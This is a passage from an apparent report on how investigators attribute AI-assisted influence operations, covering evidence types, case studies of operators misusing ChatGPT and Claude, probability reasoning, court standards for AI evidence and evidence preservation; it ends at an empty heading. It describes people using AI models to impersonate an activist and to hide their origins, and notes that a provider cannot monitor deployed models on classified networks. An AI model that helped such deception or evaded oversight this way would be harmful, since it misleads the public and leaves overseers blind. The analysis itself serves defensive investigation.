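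In April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot monitor Claude or shut it down once the Pentagon has deployed it (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). It also said it could not manipulate the model on classified networks (Newsday, 2026). Anthropic made these statements in a lawsuit over whether it was a security risk, so it had a reason to stress how little control it had. But its description is plausible, because classified networks are built to keep outsiders from seeing what happens on them.

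If that is accurate, Anthropic's logs cannot show whether Claude ranked the school in Minab. The source close to the company who said Claude drew up no target lists would then have had to rely on something else, such as what the military told Anthropic or how engineers had set up the system.

The same gap appears wherever customers control the computers. The Chinese air-defence software was also connected to a model that the software's developer ran on an internal network, and Anthropic could see only the work done with Claude. Cloud companies likewise know more about what they sold than about what customers did with it. A provider can still say which version of a model it delivered, what the contract allowed and how the model behaved in tests before delivery, but the prompts, the answers and the record of who approved a target stay with the armed forces that used the model.

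## Naming the people and organisations behind an operation

After a missile strike, it is often clear whose armed forces fired, and the dispute is about how they chose the target, but the people behind an influence operation hide who they are. An investigator who has shown that a set of accounts belong together still has to find out which organisation ran them, and then whether a government, party or company ordered the work.

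Many investigations stop before naming anyone. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, uses the term "information manipulation set" for a collection of behaviours, tools and resources that presumably come from one actor, even if nobody knows who it is. A name such as CopyCop also identifies an operation without identifying who is behind it. The EEAS (2026) detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in 2025. It attributed 29% of them to Russia and 6% to China, and left the rest unattributed.

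### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, sort the evidence into three types. Technical evidence consists of traces such as internet addresses, domain registrations and financial ties. Behavioural evidence is about how the operation works, for example when its accounts post and how they amplify each other. Contextual evidence covers the content, the language and the political situation, including who stands to benefit. Investigators also need to assess, legally and ethically, whether naming somebody is proportionate and what might follow.

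In the Lakeside Courier example, the leaked invoice is technical evidence that identifies the marketing agency. If the sixty invented residents always comment within minutes of a new article, that is behavioural evidence that one operator controls them. The articles' support for the lithium mine is contextual evidence, but it does not single out a sponsor. According to Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024), context and behaviour together help determine which actor might benefit.

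Some technical evidence is weak. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) examines the website of a Russian foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also founded the Internet Research Agency. The domain's registered owner is a "Private Person", the site uses free security certificates, and it shares an internet address with about 1,700 other sites. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves a connection to the state, but argue that the combination raises confidence in one. The increase is probably small, because many cheap websites have all three features. The foundation's public association with Prigozhin is far better evidence.

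Platforms and intelligence agencies usually hold the best technical evidence, and they tend to publish their conclusions without the data. This makes attributions look better supported than they are. Of 59 research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 19 made their own attribution, 26 repeated somebody else's, ten added evidence to somebody else's and four made no attribution. Three reports that name the same country may therefore all depend on one platform's finding. Only ten of the 59 stated how confident they were.

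### From an operator to a government

Smith and colleagues distinguish four levels of precision. An attribution may name only the country where the operators were based. It may link individuals to an organisation, such as an army, without showing that the operation was official policy. It may show that an organisation was acting for a government, for example through a procurement contract. The most precise attributions name the individuals, their organisation and the government they worked for.

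Phrases such as "Kremlin-backed" blur these levels. To describe a government's part more exactly, Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. These are five of its ten categories:

| Category | What the government does | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| State-encouraged | Encourages an operation that others control | Officials endorse or repeat its claims |
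| State-shaped | Gives some support, such as informal coordination | Operators and officials sit on the same board, or the operation's claims change along with official ones |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates outside operators and helps them, often secretly | Contracts, shared information, technical help |
| State-ordered | Directs outside operators to act for it | Instructions, substantial funding |
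| State-executed | Uses its own staff and resources | Proof that government employees did the work under government control |

The evidence for the first two categories is often ambiguous. Officials may repeat a claim because it is popular and suits them, and an independent supporter of a government will change position when the government does. Healey also includes a category for officials who act without their government's approval, so proving that an official took part does not prove that the operation was government policy.

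The EEAS has a similar scheme for classifying individual outlets by their ties to a state. Official state channels and state-controlled media have open ties. State-linked channels hide their ties. State-aligned channels have no proven ties but consistently support the state's positions, so the label "aligned" describes what an outlet publishes and doesn't identify who runs it.

Hired contractors make it especially difficult to identify who is behind an operation. In a database of platform takedowns that Pamment and Smith examined, public relations, marketing and communications companies accounted for 21% of attributed operations, the largest share of any group, compared with 7% for governments. Many of these companies were probably working for clients, but a platform's data seldom shows who the client was. Evidence of that, such as payment records or private messages, usually has to come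 from outside the platform.

Sometimes an operation's plans depend on something only a government could provide. The operator who used Claude to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that using those relatives as leverage would require help from China's domestic security services. This is better evidence of a state connection than the fact that China would benefit from the operation. Even so, Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security and not part of it.

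Identifying the operator also doesn't settle whether a state is legally responsible, as Opinio Juris' *State Outsourcing of Information Operations* (2025) explains. International law generally treats a contractor's actions as a state's own if the contractor acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Encouragement alone is not normally enough.

### The International Burke Institute

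OpenAI's investigation of the International Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts. A group of ChatGPT users used Russian prompts to generate comments, mostly in English, that promoted the institute's articles. OpenAI found the comments on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from apparently ordinary users who posted little else. Because the institute's own Substack account published some of the generated replies, the ChatGPT users either had access to that account or worked with somebody who did.

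Other work by the same users linked them to a group of Telegram channels. One of them wrote German posts for a channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. This second user was probably helping to run the channels, since a regular reader might want summaries but would be unlikely to design the logos.

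OpenAI concluded that the accounts very likely originated in Russia. The users connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic signs that they were Russian. Their Russian prompts do not establish where they were, since many people in Israel, where the institute claimed to be based, also speak Russian. The phrase "the Svetofor coalition" on the institute's website suggests a Slavic-speaking author but does not establish a location either. OpenAI did not publish the account data that placed the users in Russia.

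Anyone could check the website, which was registered in February 2025. It listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Three people, including Kate Hooper of the Migration Policy Institute, wrote one of its copied articles, about migration, but the website credited it to Kate Howell and used the photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry with that name. Such errors show that the website misled its readers, but not that the ChatGPT users built it.

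The institute also published a "sovereignty index", which OpenAI considers the operation's most notable feature. OpenAI says the index was meant to praise Russia and denigrate Western countries, though one of the institute's reports ranked the United States first before accusing President Trump of giving up some of the country's autonomy. The institute's reports were especially critical of countries that oppose Russia's war in Ukraine. This is contextual evidence of a pro-Russian purpose, but it doesn't help establish whether a ministry, a businessman or no one sponsored the operation.

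OpenAI did not name a sponsor, or any Russian organisation as the operator. It found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in submissions to journals or other publications. It could not determine how they were connected to the institute or to the users in Russia; they could have been partners, employees or people who had been deceived. The evidence therefore supports Smith and colleagues' least precise level, operators based in Russia. OpenAI's title accurately calls it a campaign "from Russia", but calling it "a Russian government campaign" would be inaccurate. An investigator could try to establish who was behind the campaign by finding out who paid for the domain, or by asking the people in Israel to say who recruited them.

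### Five Anthropic cases compared

Anthropic's September 2026 report names operators on very different amounts of evidence. It is most convincing about three Iranian institutions: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a regional Islamic Propaganda Office and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The attribution started from the users' own statements about where they worked. Those statements could have been false, but the users had taken steps to hide their location when they registered, and their documents carried official branding in the footers. One set of documents contained complete organisational plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader. Public sources confirmed the roles of one operation's leaders, and public sources combined with account data linked another operation to a director-level official at the Bina Observatory. Because these different kinds of evidence agree,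 the attribution does not depend on believing the users.

In the Malaysian case, Anthropic named BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, as the seller of a platform for manipulating elections. Anthropic based this partly on the operator's own documents, which advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations. It also published domains, server addresses and code repositories, but did not explain which records tied them to the company.

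The buyer's identity is much less certain. Somebody requested a million artificial views for the account of Malaysia's prime minister, but the request does not show that he or his office paid for them. The operator was pursuing a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success, and may have been trying to impress a potential customer.

The third case involved the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then imitate him in live conversations with his contacts. The attribution depends on Anthropic's finding that at least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media outlets.

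It is harder to establish who gave the orders. The accounts did not share infrastructure, but their users used the same AI agent and written playbook. A committee approved content, and users often wrote "per our contract". Anthropic considered central direction likely but could not verify its extent. That caution is justified because colleagues can share tools and editors even if their leaders never approved impersonating an activist.

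Anthropic linked an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to government officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with high confidence. A master instruction file, which the operator reused across hundreds of sessions, listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The operator's activities were also consistent with this link. The operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with a rule that neither speech should mention the UAE, and compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan.

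The instruction file listing those officials as recipients is the most important published evidence, but a consultant who hoped to sell them work might also list them. Anthropic found that the operator funded the network of about 300 social media accounts, but did not explain where the operator's money came from. In its heading, Anthropic calls the operation "UAE-directed", which is a stronger claim than a link to officials. Anthropic may have more evidence than it published, but the published evidence makes direction by the government plausible without proving it.

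Anthropic attributed the operation in Bangladesh to a single person in Gaibandha District and named no sponsor. The only sign of a sponsor was that the stories favoured the Awami League. Some stories also suited India's interests, so by the same reasoning one would suspect the Indian government, but Anthropic found no evidence of its involvement either.

### Language and skill as clues

Investigators have long looked for mistakes that reveal a writer's native language, and 24% of the reports Pamment and Smith reviewed used some form of linguistic analysis. AI makes such mistakes rarer. In the Burke Institute case, the awkward language OpenAI highlighted was in material that ChatGPT had apparently not written, such as the Svetofor article. A Telegram channel posing as an American outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The best evidence of the operators' language was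 in their prompts, which only OpenAI could see.

Good writing in the local language is no longer evidence of local help. The operator recruiting informants in Syria, for example, knew no Arabic. Political vocabulary may remain more useful as evidence, because a fluent translation can preserve it. Most of the output in the MEK-linked operation replaced the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". An unpaid supporter could also use that version, so it links the operation to the movement but does not show who employed the operator.

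Technical sophistication has also become a weaker clue to who is behind a hacking operation. Investigators used to treat it as a sign of a state, but Anthropic no longer considers it reliable, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to find more than a dozen possible unknown software flaws in a month. A state-aligned spy, loosely connected criminals and a lone activist using stolen access keys each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

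A large volume of text does not imply that an influence operation has a large staff or a government budget. The person in Bangladesh produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories alone. Investigators can learn more from what a model cannot supply, such as internal documents, restricted data or money. AI use also creates new evidence, because operators write down their aims, rules and intended audience in instruction files. The UAE and MEK cases both depended heavily on these files, but only a provider, or somebody with access to the operator's computers, is likely to see them.

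### False and planted clues

Pamment and Smith warn that an operation's content can mislead investigators because operators can make it look like somebody else's work. Many operations use someone else's identity to mislead their audience. In the UAE case, for example, the operator created a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Planted clues are instead meant for investigators to find.

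A clue is more trustworthy if it would be hard to fake and the operator didn't expect anyone to see it. Suppose a picture on the Lakeside Courier's website has a Russian file name. Anyone could have typed that name in a few seconds, and any visitor could find it. A year of payments from a Russian company to the marketing agency would be much harder to fake, especially if the bank's records matched the agency's. Language mistakes are now easier to plant because a model can imitate a foreign speaker's errors, not only correct them.

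Users are less likely to stage private prompts for investigators, but they may know that providers monitor those prompts. The Burke Institute users' instruction to hide their Russian origins is hard to explain as a planted clue, because they would have had to expect OpenAI to read and publish it.

Clues can also mislead when nobody planted them. For example, the source of an article is weak evidence of who republished it. The fake news site in the Malaysian operation republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and removed the sources' names. An investigator who traced the articles back might have blamed Russia or China, but Anthropic linked the operation to a company in Istanbul.

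### Who runs CopyCop

Investigators took longer to identify who was behind CopyCop than to show that its websites were connected. In March 2024, the New York Times reported that researchers at Clemson University had linked several new sites to DCWeekly, which was reportedly owned by John Mark Dougan, an American who had fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan replied that he owned the new domains too, but denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation. His reply is strong evidence that he owned the sites, but very weak evidence about whether he had a sponsor, since he would have had a reason to deny it.

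Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (May 2024) concluded that twelve sites almost certainly had the same operators, because they shared security certificates, design files, invented journalists and hosting. It described the network only as "likely" operated from Russia and "likely" aligned with the Russian government.

Some of the evidence linking CopyCop to Russia was weaker than it might appear. Pictures on its sites had Russian file names, which Recorded Future traced to headlines on the Russian news site Gazeta.ru. The names show where the operators copied the pictures from, but someone in any country could have done that. Known Russian influence networks also spread CopyCop's stories, though they might have spread any story that suited them. A server in Russia was better evidence, especially because Dougan was there too.

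The New York Times had also reported a link to remnants of the Internet Research Agency. Recorded Future found no evidence for this link except that CopyCop promoted a foundation that Prigozhin had once financed. In June, Recorded Future (2024) reported that the operators had changed some of their hosting and left fewer traces of AI use, probably in response to the publicity. The company still only "suspected" that Dougan was one of the operators.

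By September 2025, Recorded Future considered it very likely that Dougan ran the CopyCop sites with support from the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, an organisation in Moscow, and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The new technical evidence included a server in Russia that almost certainly hosted both CopyCop sites and several of Dougan's personal projects. VIGINUM, which calls the network Storm-1516 and has studied 77 of its operations, also considers it Russian.

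The shared server supports the conclusion about Dougan but not the one about the GRU. For the GRU's involvement, Recorded Future cited the Washington Post and the US Treasury, which had established links between Dougan, the Moscow centre and the GRU. The GRU had reportedly helped pay for the computers that ran CopyCop's language models. The centre was probably responsible for deepfakes and other false material about politicians, with help from Dougan and direction from the GRU. If these accounts of funding and direction are right, CopyCop belongs in the "state-ordered" category. The evidence published in May 2024 would hardly have justified a stronger label than "state-encouraged".

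## Combining the evidence and meeting a standard of proof

When investigators are ready to name somebody, they usually have several pieces of evidence of very uneven quality, as they did for CopyCop. To judge how probable a conclusion is, they need to know how strongly each piece supports it and how much the pieces overlap. How strong the evidence must be depends on what they will use the conclusion for, because evidence that easily justifies an investigation may be far too weak for a conviction.

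### Multiplying the odds

Suppose that 10,000 small news sites cover disputes like the one over the lithium mine, and that 100 of them belong to one influence operation. For a site picked at random, the odds that it belongs to the operation are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. These are the prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone looks at evidence about that site. A detector then flags the site. It flags 80% of the operation's sites and 1% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 80. The rule for updating is

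new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds rise to 80 to 99, which is a probability of 80/179, or about 45%. (This is the base-rate calculation from the beginning, written another way.)

A second test also flags the site. Across all 10,000 sites, it flags 80% of the operation's and 4% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds become 1,600 to 99, a probability of about 94%. But if both tests look for much the same phrases, most of the innocent sites with those phrases will set off both.

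| | Operation's sites | Other sites | Chance that such a site belongs to the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| First test flags it | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Both flag it, with unrelated mistakes | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Both flag it, and the second largely repeats the first | 76 | 47 | 62% |

In the last row, the second test flagged 95% of the operation's remaining sites and 47.5% of the innocent ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore only 2, although its error rates over all the sites had not changed. The ratio to use for a second finding is

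P(second finding, given the first, if the claim is true) / P(second finding, given the first, if the claim is false)

where P means probability. Developers usually publish error rates for one detector at a time, and those rates don't reveal this number. Somebody has to run both detectors on the same innocent texts and count how often they go wrong together.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence, and investigators often disagree about them.

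| Prior odds | After a finding worth 80 | Plus one worth 2 | Plus one worth 20 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 999 | 7% | 14% | 62% |
| 1 to 99 | 45% | 62% | 94% |
| 1 to 9 | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Negative results also belong in the calculation. If a third, unrelated test as accurate as the first does not flag the site, that result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2, and the probability drops from 94% to about 77%. An investigator who runs a dozen tests and publishes only the two positive results omits evidence against the conclusion.

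A likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim. "Russia used ChatGPT to attack an election" contains four claims. If each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones are true, the whole sentence is about 66% likely to be true. Strong evidence for the first claim can't make up for weak evidence for the last.

Nobody has measured a likelihood ratio for much of the evidence in real cases. For example, no one knows how often innocent websites have pictures with Russian file names. In such cases, a range is more useful than a single figure. If the second finding's likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 20, the analyst can report a probability "between 62% and 94%, depending on how far the two tests overlap".

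### Several reports, one source

Readers can easily make the same error with published reports. Suppose three newspapers report that a certain marketing agency ran the Lakeside Courier, and each report is 20 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The prior odds are 1 to 99. A reader who treats the reports as independent multiplies these odds by 20 three times and gets a probability of about 99%. If all three reporters relied on the same leaked invoice and none of them checked it, the reader should multiply by 20 only once, which gives about 17%.

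Several reports can rest on a single source. Nearly half of the reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed repeated somebody else's attribution, and several newspapers' accounts of the Minab strike drew on people familiar with the same Pentagon inquiry. The tedious but simple remedy is to record the source of each fact in every document, group the documents by origin, and count each origin once.

A second investigator's finding counts as separate evidence if that investigator could have found that the first was wrong, even if the two shared a tip, as in the Kenyan case. A newspaper that compared an invoice with the agency's bank records could have found such an error, unlike three newspapers that only copied the invoice, so its report should get its own ratio.

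### Probability words and confidence levels

American intelligence agencies share a common scale for words such as "likely", set out in a directive called ICD 203. The directive, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), allows analysts two sets of terms and discourages them from mixing them.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
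| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

On this scale, the 62% in the worked case is "likely" and the 94% is "very likely". The scale has no word for 100%.

Confidence is separate from probability. It describes how good the grounds for a judgement are, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analysts' understanding of the subject. An analyst can be highly confident in a middling probability. For example, someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got heads about half the time has excellent grounds for giving the next toss a 50% chance of heads. In the worked case, an investigator could give the 62% figure with high confidence after measuring the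 overlap between the two tests, but should give it with low confidence if the overlap was a guess.

Under the directive, analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A research paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written with information up to April 2019, shows that the two are nevertheless not fully separable. In its example, an analyst writes that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, then states low confidence in that judgement. The combination is nonsensical because nobody can be nearly certain on poor grounds.

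The paper also describes how badly the system has worked. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for probability and letters for trust in the sources, then stopped. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction used undefined confidence levels. ICD 203 did not define them either, so agencies wrote their own criteria. They all put most weight on the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

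AI companies have inherited this confusion. Anthropic had "high confidence" that an operation was linked to UAE officials but gave no probability. Recorded Future called Dougan's role in CopyCop "very likely", which would mean 80–95% only if the company uses the American scale. A clearer attribution would state the likelihood and the confidence in separate sentences, for example: "The agency very likely ran the Lakeside Courier. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the invoice matches the agency's other paperwork but we have seen only a photograph of it."

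### What each decision requires

How probable a claim has to be before somebody acts on it depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the accused ran the operation, *F* the harm of accusing an innocent party and *S* the harm of doing nothing about a guilty one. Acting does less harm on average when (1 − *p*)*F* is smaller than *pS*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *S*)

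If a false accusation is as bad as failing to accuse a guilty party, the threshold for making an accusation is 50%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which, taken literally, gives a threshold of 91%. Courts don't use such a number, but the calculation shows why different decisions need different amounts of evidence.

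| Decision | Usual test | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | None for journalists and researchers | Wastes time, and may invade someone's privacy |
| Ban an account | The company's terms and its own judgement | Cuts off an innocent user |
| Name a government | None for a public statement | Starts a diplomatic dispute and hides the real sponsor |
| Impose sanctions | UK: reasonable grounds to suspect. EU: a sufficiently solid factual basis | Freezes an innocent person's money |
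| Convict | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Imprisons an innocent person |

A 45% probability is ample reason to keep investigating, since further checks have few downsides. Even 7% might be enough if the checks use only public records.

A ban is more serious but usually reversible. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires social networks to explain suspensions to users and let them complain, but the companies decide how much evidence they need. A company that bans 1,000 accounts, each with a 94% chance of belonging to an operation, should expect about 60 of the bans to be wrong, so a good appeal process matters as much as the threshold for banning.

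Governments can publicly accuse each other without meeting a legal standard of proof. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts online, but did not say how. Sanctions do have a legal standard, but it can be low. Under British law, a minister needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that a person was involved, and such grounds can exist even when the probability of involvement is below 50%. Defenders of this standard usually argue that sanctions are meant to prevent harm and that a court can review them, but a sanctioned person may be unable to pay rent while waiting for that review.

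#### When a state is legally responsible

To hold a state responsible under international law, the accuser has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it breached an obligation. If GRU officers run an operation themselves, their conduct counts as Russia's because they are part of the state. For contractors and other outsiders, the dispute is usually about control, which the International Court of Justice has interpreted strictly. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this was not enough to attribute all the rebels' acts to the United States. For that, the court required the state to have had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place.

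In CopyCop's case, then, GRU money for computers would not be enough on its own to make Dougan's articles acts of the Russian state. Evidence that the GRU directed particular stories would be much stronger. For Russia to be legally responsible, the articles would also have to breach international law. States may not intervene coercively in each other's internal affairs, but lawyers disagree about whether lying to another country's voters is coercion. More serious charges also require stronger proof. In a 2007 genocide case, the same court asked for evidence that was "fully conclusive".

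### What American courts require of a method

An investigator who wants to use a detector's result in an American federal court normally needs an expert witness, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs what experts may say. Since an amendment in 2023, the rule's text has stated that the side offering the expert must show that it meets the requirements more likely than not. There are four:

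1. The testimony will help the judge or jury.
2. The expert used sufficient facts or data.
3. The principles and methods are reliable.
4. The expert applied them reliably to the case.

Text detectors are most likely to fail the last two requirements of Rule 702. A detector with an excellent record on 500-word English essays may still be unreliable on 40-word posts in Bengali. Rule 702 also determines only whether the jury may hear the evidence, so the jury can still reject evidence that passes.

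Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover AI output presented without an expert, such as a face-recognition match printed out by a police officer who doesn't know how the program works. A committee of judges and lawyers drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives an earlier wording, which applied Rule 702's four tests to "machine-generated evidence". The public could comment on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

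The comments were mixed, according to a May report to the committee's parent body by its chair, Judge Jesse Furman (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Some respondents saw no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most respondents thought "machine-generated" was too broad, so the committee's redraft covers only artificial intelligence. The redraft ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system, and it requires the side using the evidence to give notice. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

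The redraft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a program that predicts whether a chatbot wrote an article. But it is not law. The committee did not send it out for new comments, and the parent committee took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, and judges have to improvise when none does.

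#### When somebody calls the evidence a deepfake

Investigators who bring a recording to court may have to defend its authenticity. Under the present rules, a judge admits a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, which is a low bar. The rules committee has a working draft, Rule 901(c), that would set a higher bar for disputed items. A party claiming that an item is a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that AI fabricated it. Only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

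The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few such disputes have reached the courts. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with one, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Mitchell, in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, found the few existing decisions "staggeringly inconsistent".

Canadian courts face the same problem. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new, non-binding guidance for judges. Under this guidance, judges should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it merely because deepfakes exist nor dismissing it without consideration. In the Ontario case *R. v. Medow*, the court agreed that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera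 footage. In November, Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province was also drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

#### Rulings on AI detectors

The clearest rulings on AI-detection evidence concern universities rather than influence operations. Adelphi University in New York found that a first-year student had used AI to write a history essay. According to Newsday, the university told the court that the detector Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool", and that the professor had also considered the essay's content. On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber called the finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" (quoted in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student*, 2026) and ordered the university to clear the student's record.

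The Adelphi ruling is mainly about fairness. According to the law firm Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, the judge faulted Adelphi for failing to consider the student's evidence, which prevented a meaningful appeal. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* adds that Adelphi had not substantially followed its own procedures. The court did not decide whether a detector's score can meet Rule 702, which does not govern university hearings.

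Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reported that another student lost a challenge to expulsion, this time from the University of Minnesota, because the court found that substantial evidence supported the decision. Faculty members had said that the exam answers showed signs of AI use. In both cases the court reviewed the university's decision and did not hold a fresh trial on who wrote the text, so neither result shows whether the student used AI.

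Some institutions require more than a detector's result even though no lawsuit forced them to. The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal, for *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, that its instructors need additional evidence to show that AI use was more likely than not. An investigator accusing a news site should meet at least the same standard.

### What a detector's owner has to disclose

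Nobody can contest a score of "97% AI" without knowing how the program produced it. *Deepfakes in Court* argues that detection tools have proved unreliable and biased and that no foolproof method exists. The claim that they are unreliable and biased is too broad for long English texts, on which Epoch AI found very few errors. But a court can only tell a good detector from a bad one if the owner discloses the evidence.

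Furman's committee listed what judges should look at under the draft Rule 707: whether the training data represents the people or material in the case, whether anybody has validated the system in similar circumstances, which records it keeps and deletes, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can get access to it. For a text or model detector, that means disclosing at least:

- the exact version, the threshold, and whether the owner chose the threshold before seeing the test results
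- the languages, lengths and kinds of text in the validation data, and how many innocent items it contained
- both error rates, with their margins of error
- how many items the detector could not score
- the input and raw output in this case, so that somebody else can repeat the test

Chen's token-count study, whose method worked on the development pairs but failed on new ones, is a good model of disclosure. Chen published the code, the fixed threshold and cleaned records of 4,320 requests, and ran every comparison three times. One pair of Qwen models had scores ranging from 0.67 to 1.00, on either side of the 0.725 threshold, so a single run could have given either verdict. If an owner discloses only one result, the accused cannot tell whether another run would have given a different verdict.

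Companies that sell detectors have reasons to withhold information about them. According to the National Law Review, many of the most capable tools are proprietary, and a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require their error rates, training data and validation studies. Courts can partly address this with protective orders, which let the other side's expert examine a trade secret without making it public. Before buying a tool, an investigator who may end up in court should ask whether the vendor would agree to disclosure under such an order.

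### Preserving and checking public evidence

Even a good analysis of a post is worth little if the post has disappeared and nobody can show what it contained. The Berkeley Protocol is the best-known guide to preserving online evidence. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first released it in 2020, mainly for people who use online material to investigate international crimes and human rights violations. It is guidance, so following it does not guarantee that a court will admit the evidence.

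*Capture* requires more than a screenshot, because anybody can alter one. For an article in the Lakeside Courier, the investigator should save the full web address, the page's source code, an image of the whole page, the pictures as separate files with their metadata, and the surrounding comments. The investigator should also note who made the copy, when, and with what equipment. AI cases need extra records. A conversation with the site's chatbot is useful only if the record includes every question and answer in order, along with the answers the candidate models gave at the time, because a provider may retire those models before the case is over.

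The investigator next *hashes* each file, using a program to calculate a short code, or hash, from its contents. Changing one comma changes the code completely, so matching hashes show that a file is the same as the one the investigator hashed. They do not show that the article was true or that the copy was accurate to begin with. Someone could alter a file and calculate a new hash, so it is safer to lodge the original hash with an outside party on the same day.

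The *chain of custody* is the list of everyone who has held the file, when they held it, and what they did to it. Analysts work on copies and leave the original untouched.

The protocol divides verification into three parts. Source analysis covers who first posted the material and whether they could have had it. Technical analysis examines the file and its metadata. Content analysis compares what the material shows with other facts, such as whether the buildings in a supposed protest photograph existed on that date. A case in Texas shows why the source matters. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, which prosecutors used to obtain an indictment. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination caught the fake, and no proof that AI produced it. The prosecutors later dropped the case,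 and the truth came out through the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice.

Protecting sources can conflict with this record-keeping. Suppose only three people at the marketing agency could open the leaked invoice. A published photograph of it, with a printer mark or a file date, might identify the employee who leaked it. The investigator should keep the source's identity in encrypted storage, apart from the evidence, and publish a copy with such details removed while preserving the original. They should also warn the source that a court may demand the original, and should not promise secrecy they can't deliver.

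### Whom to name and what to publish

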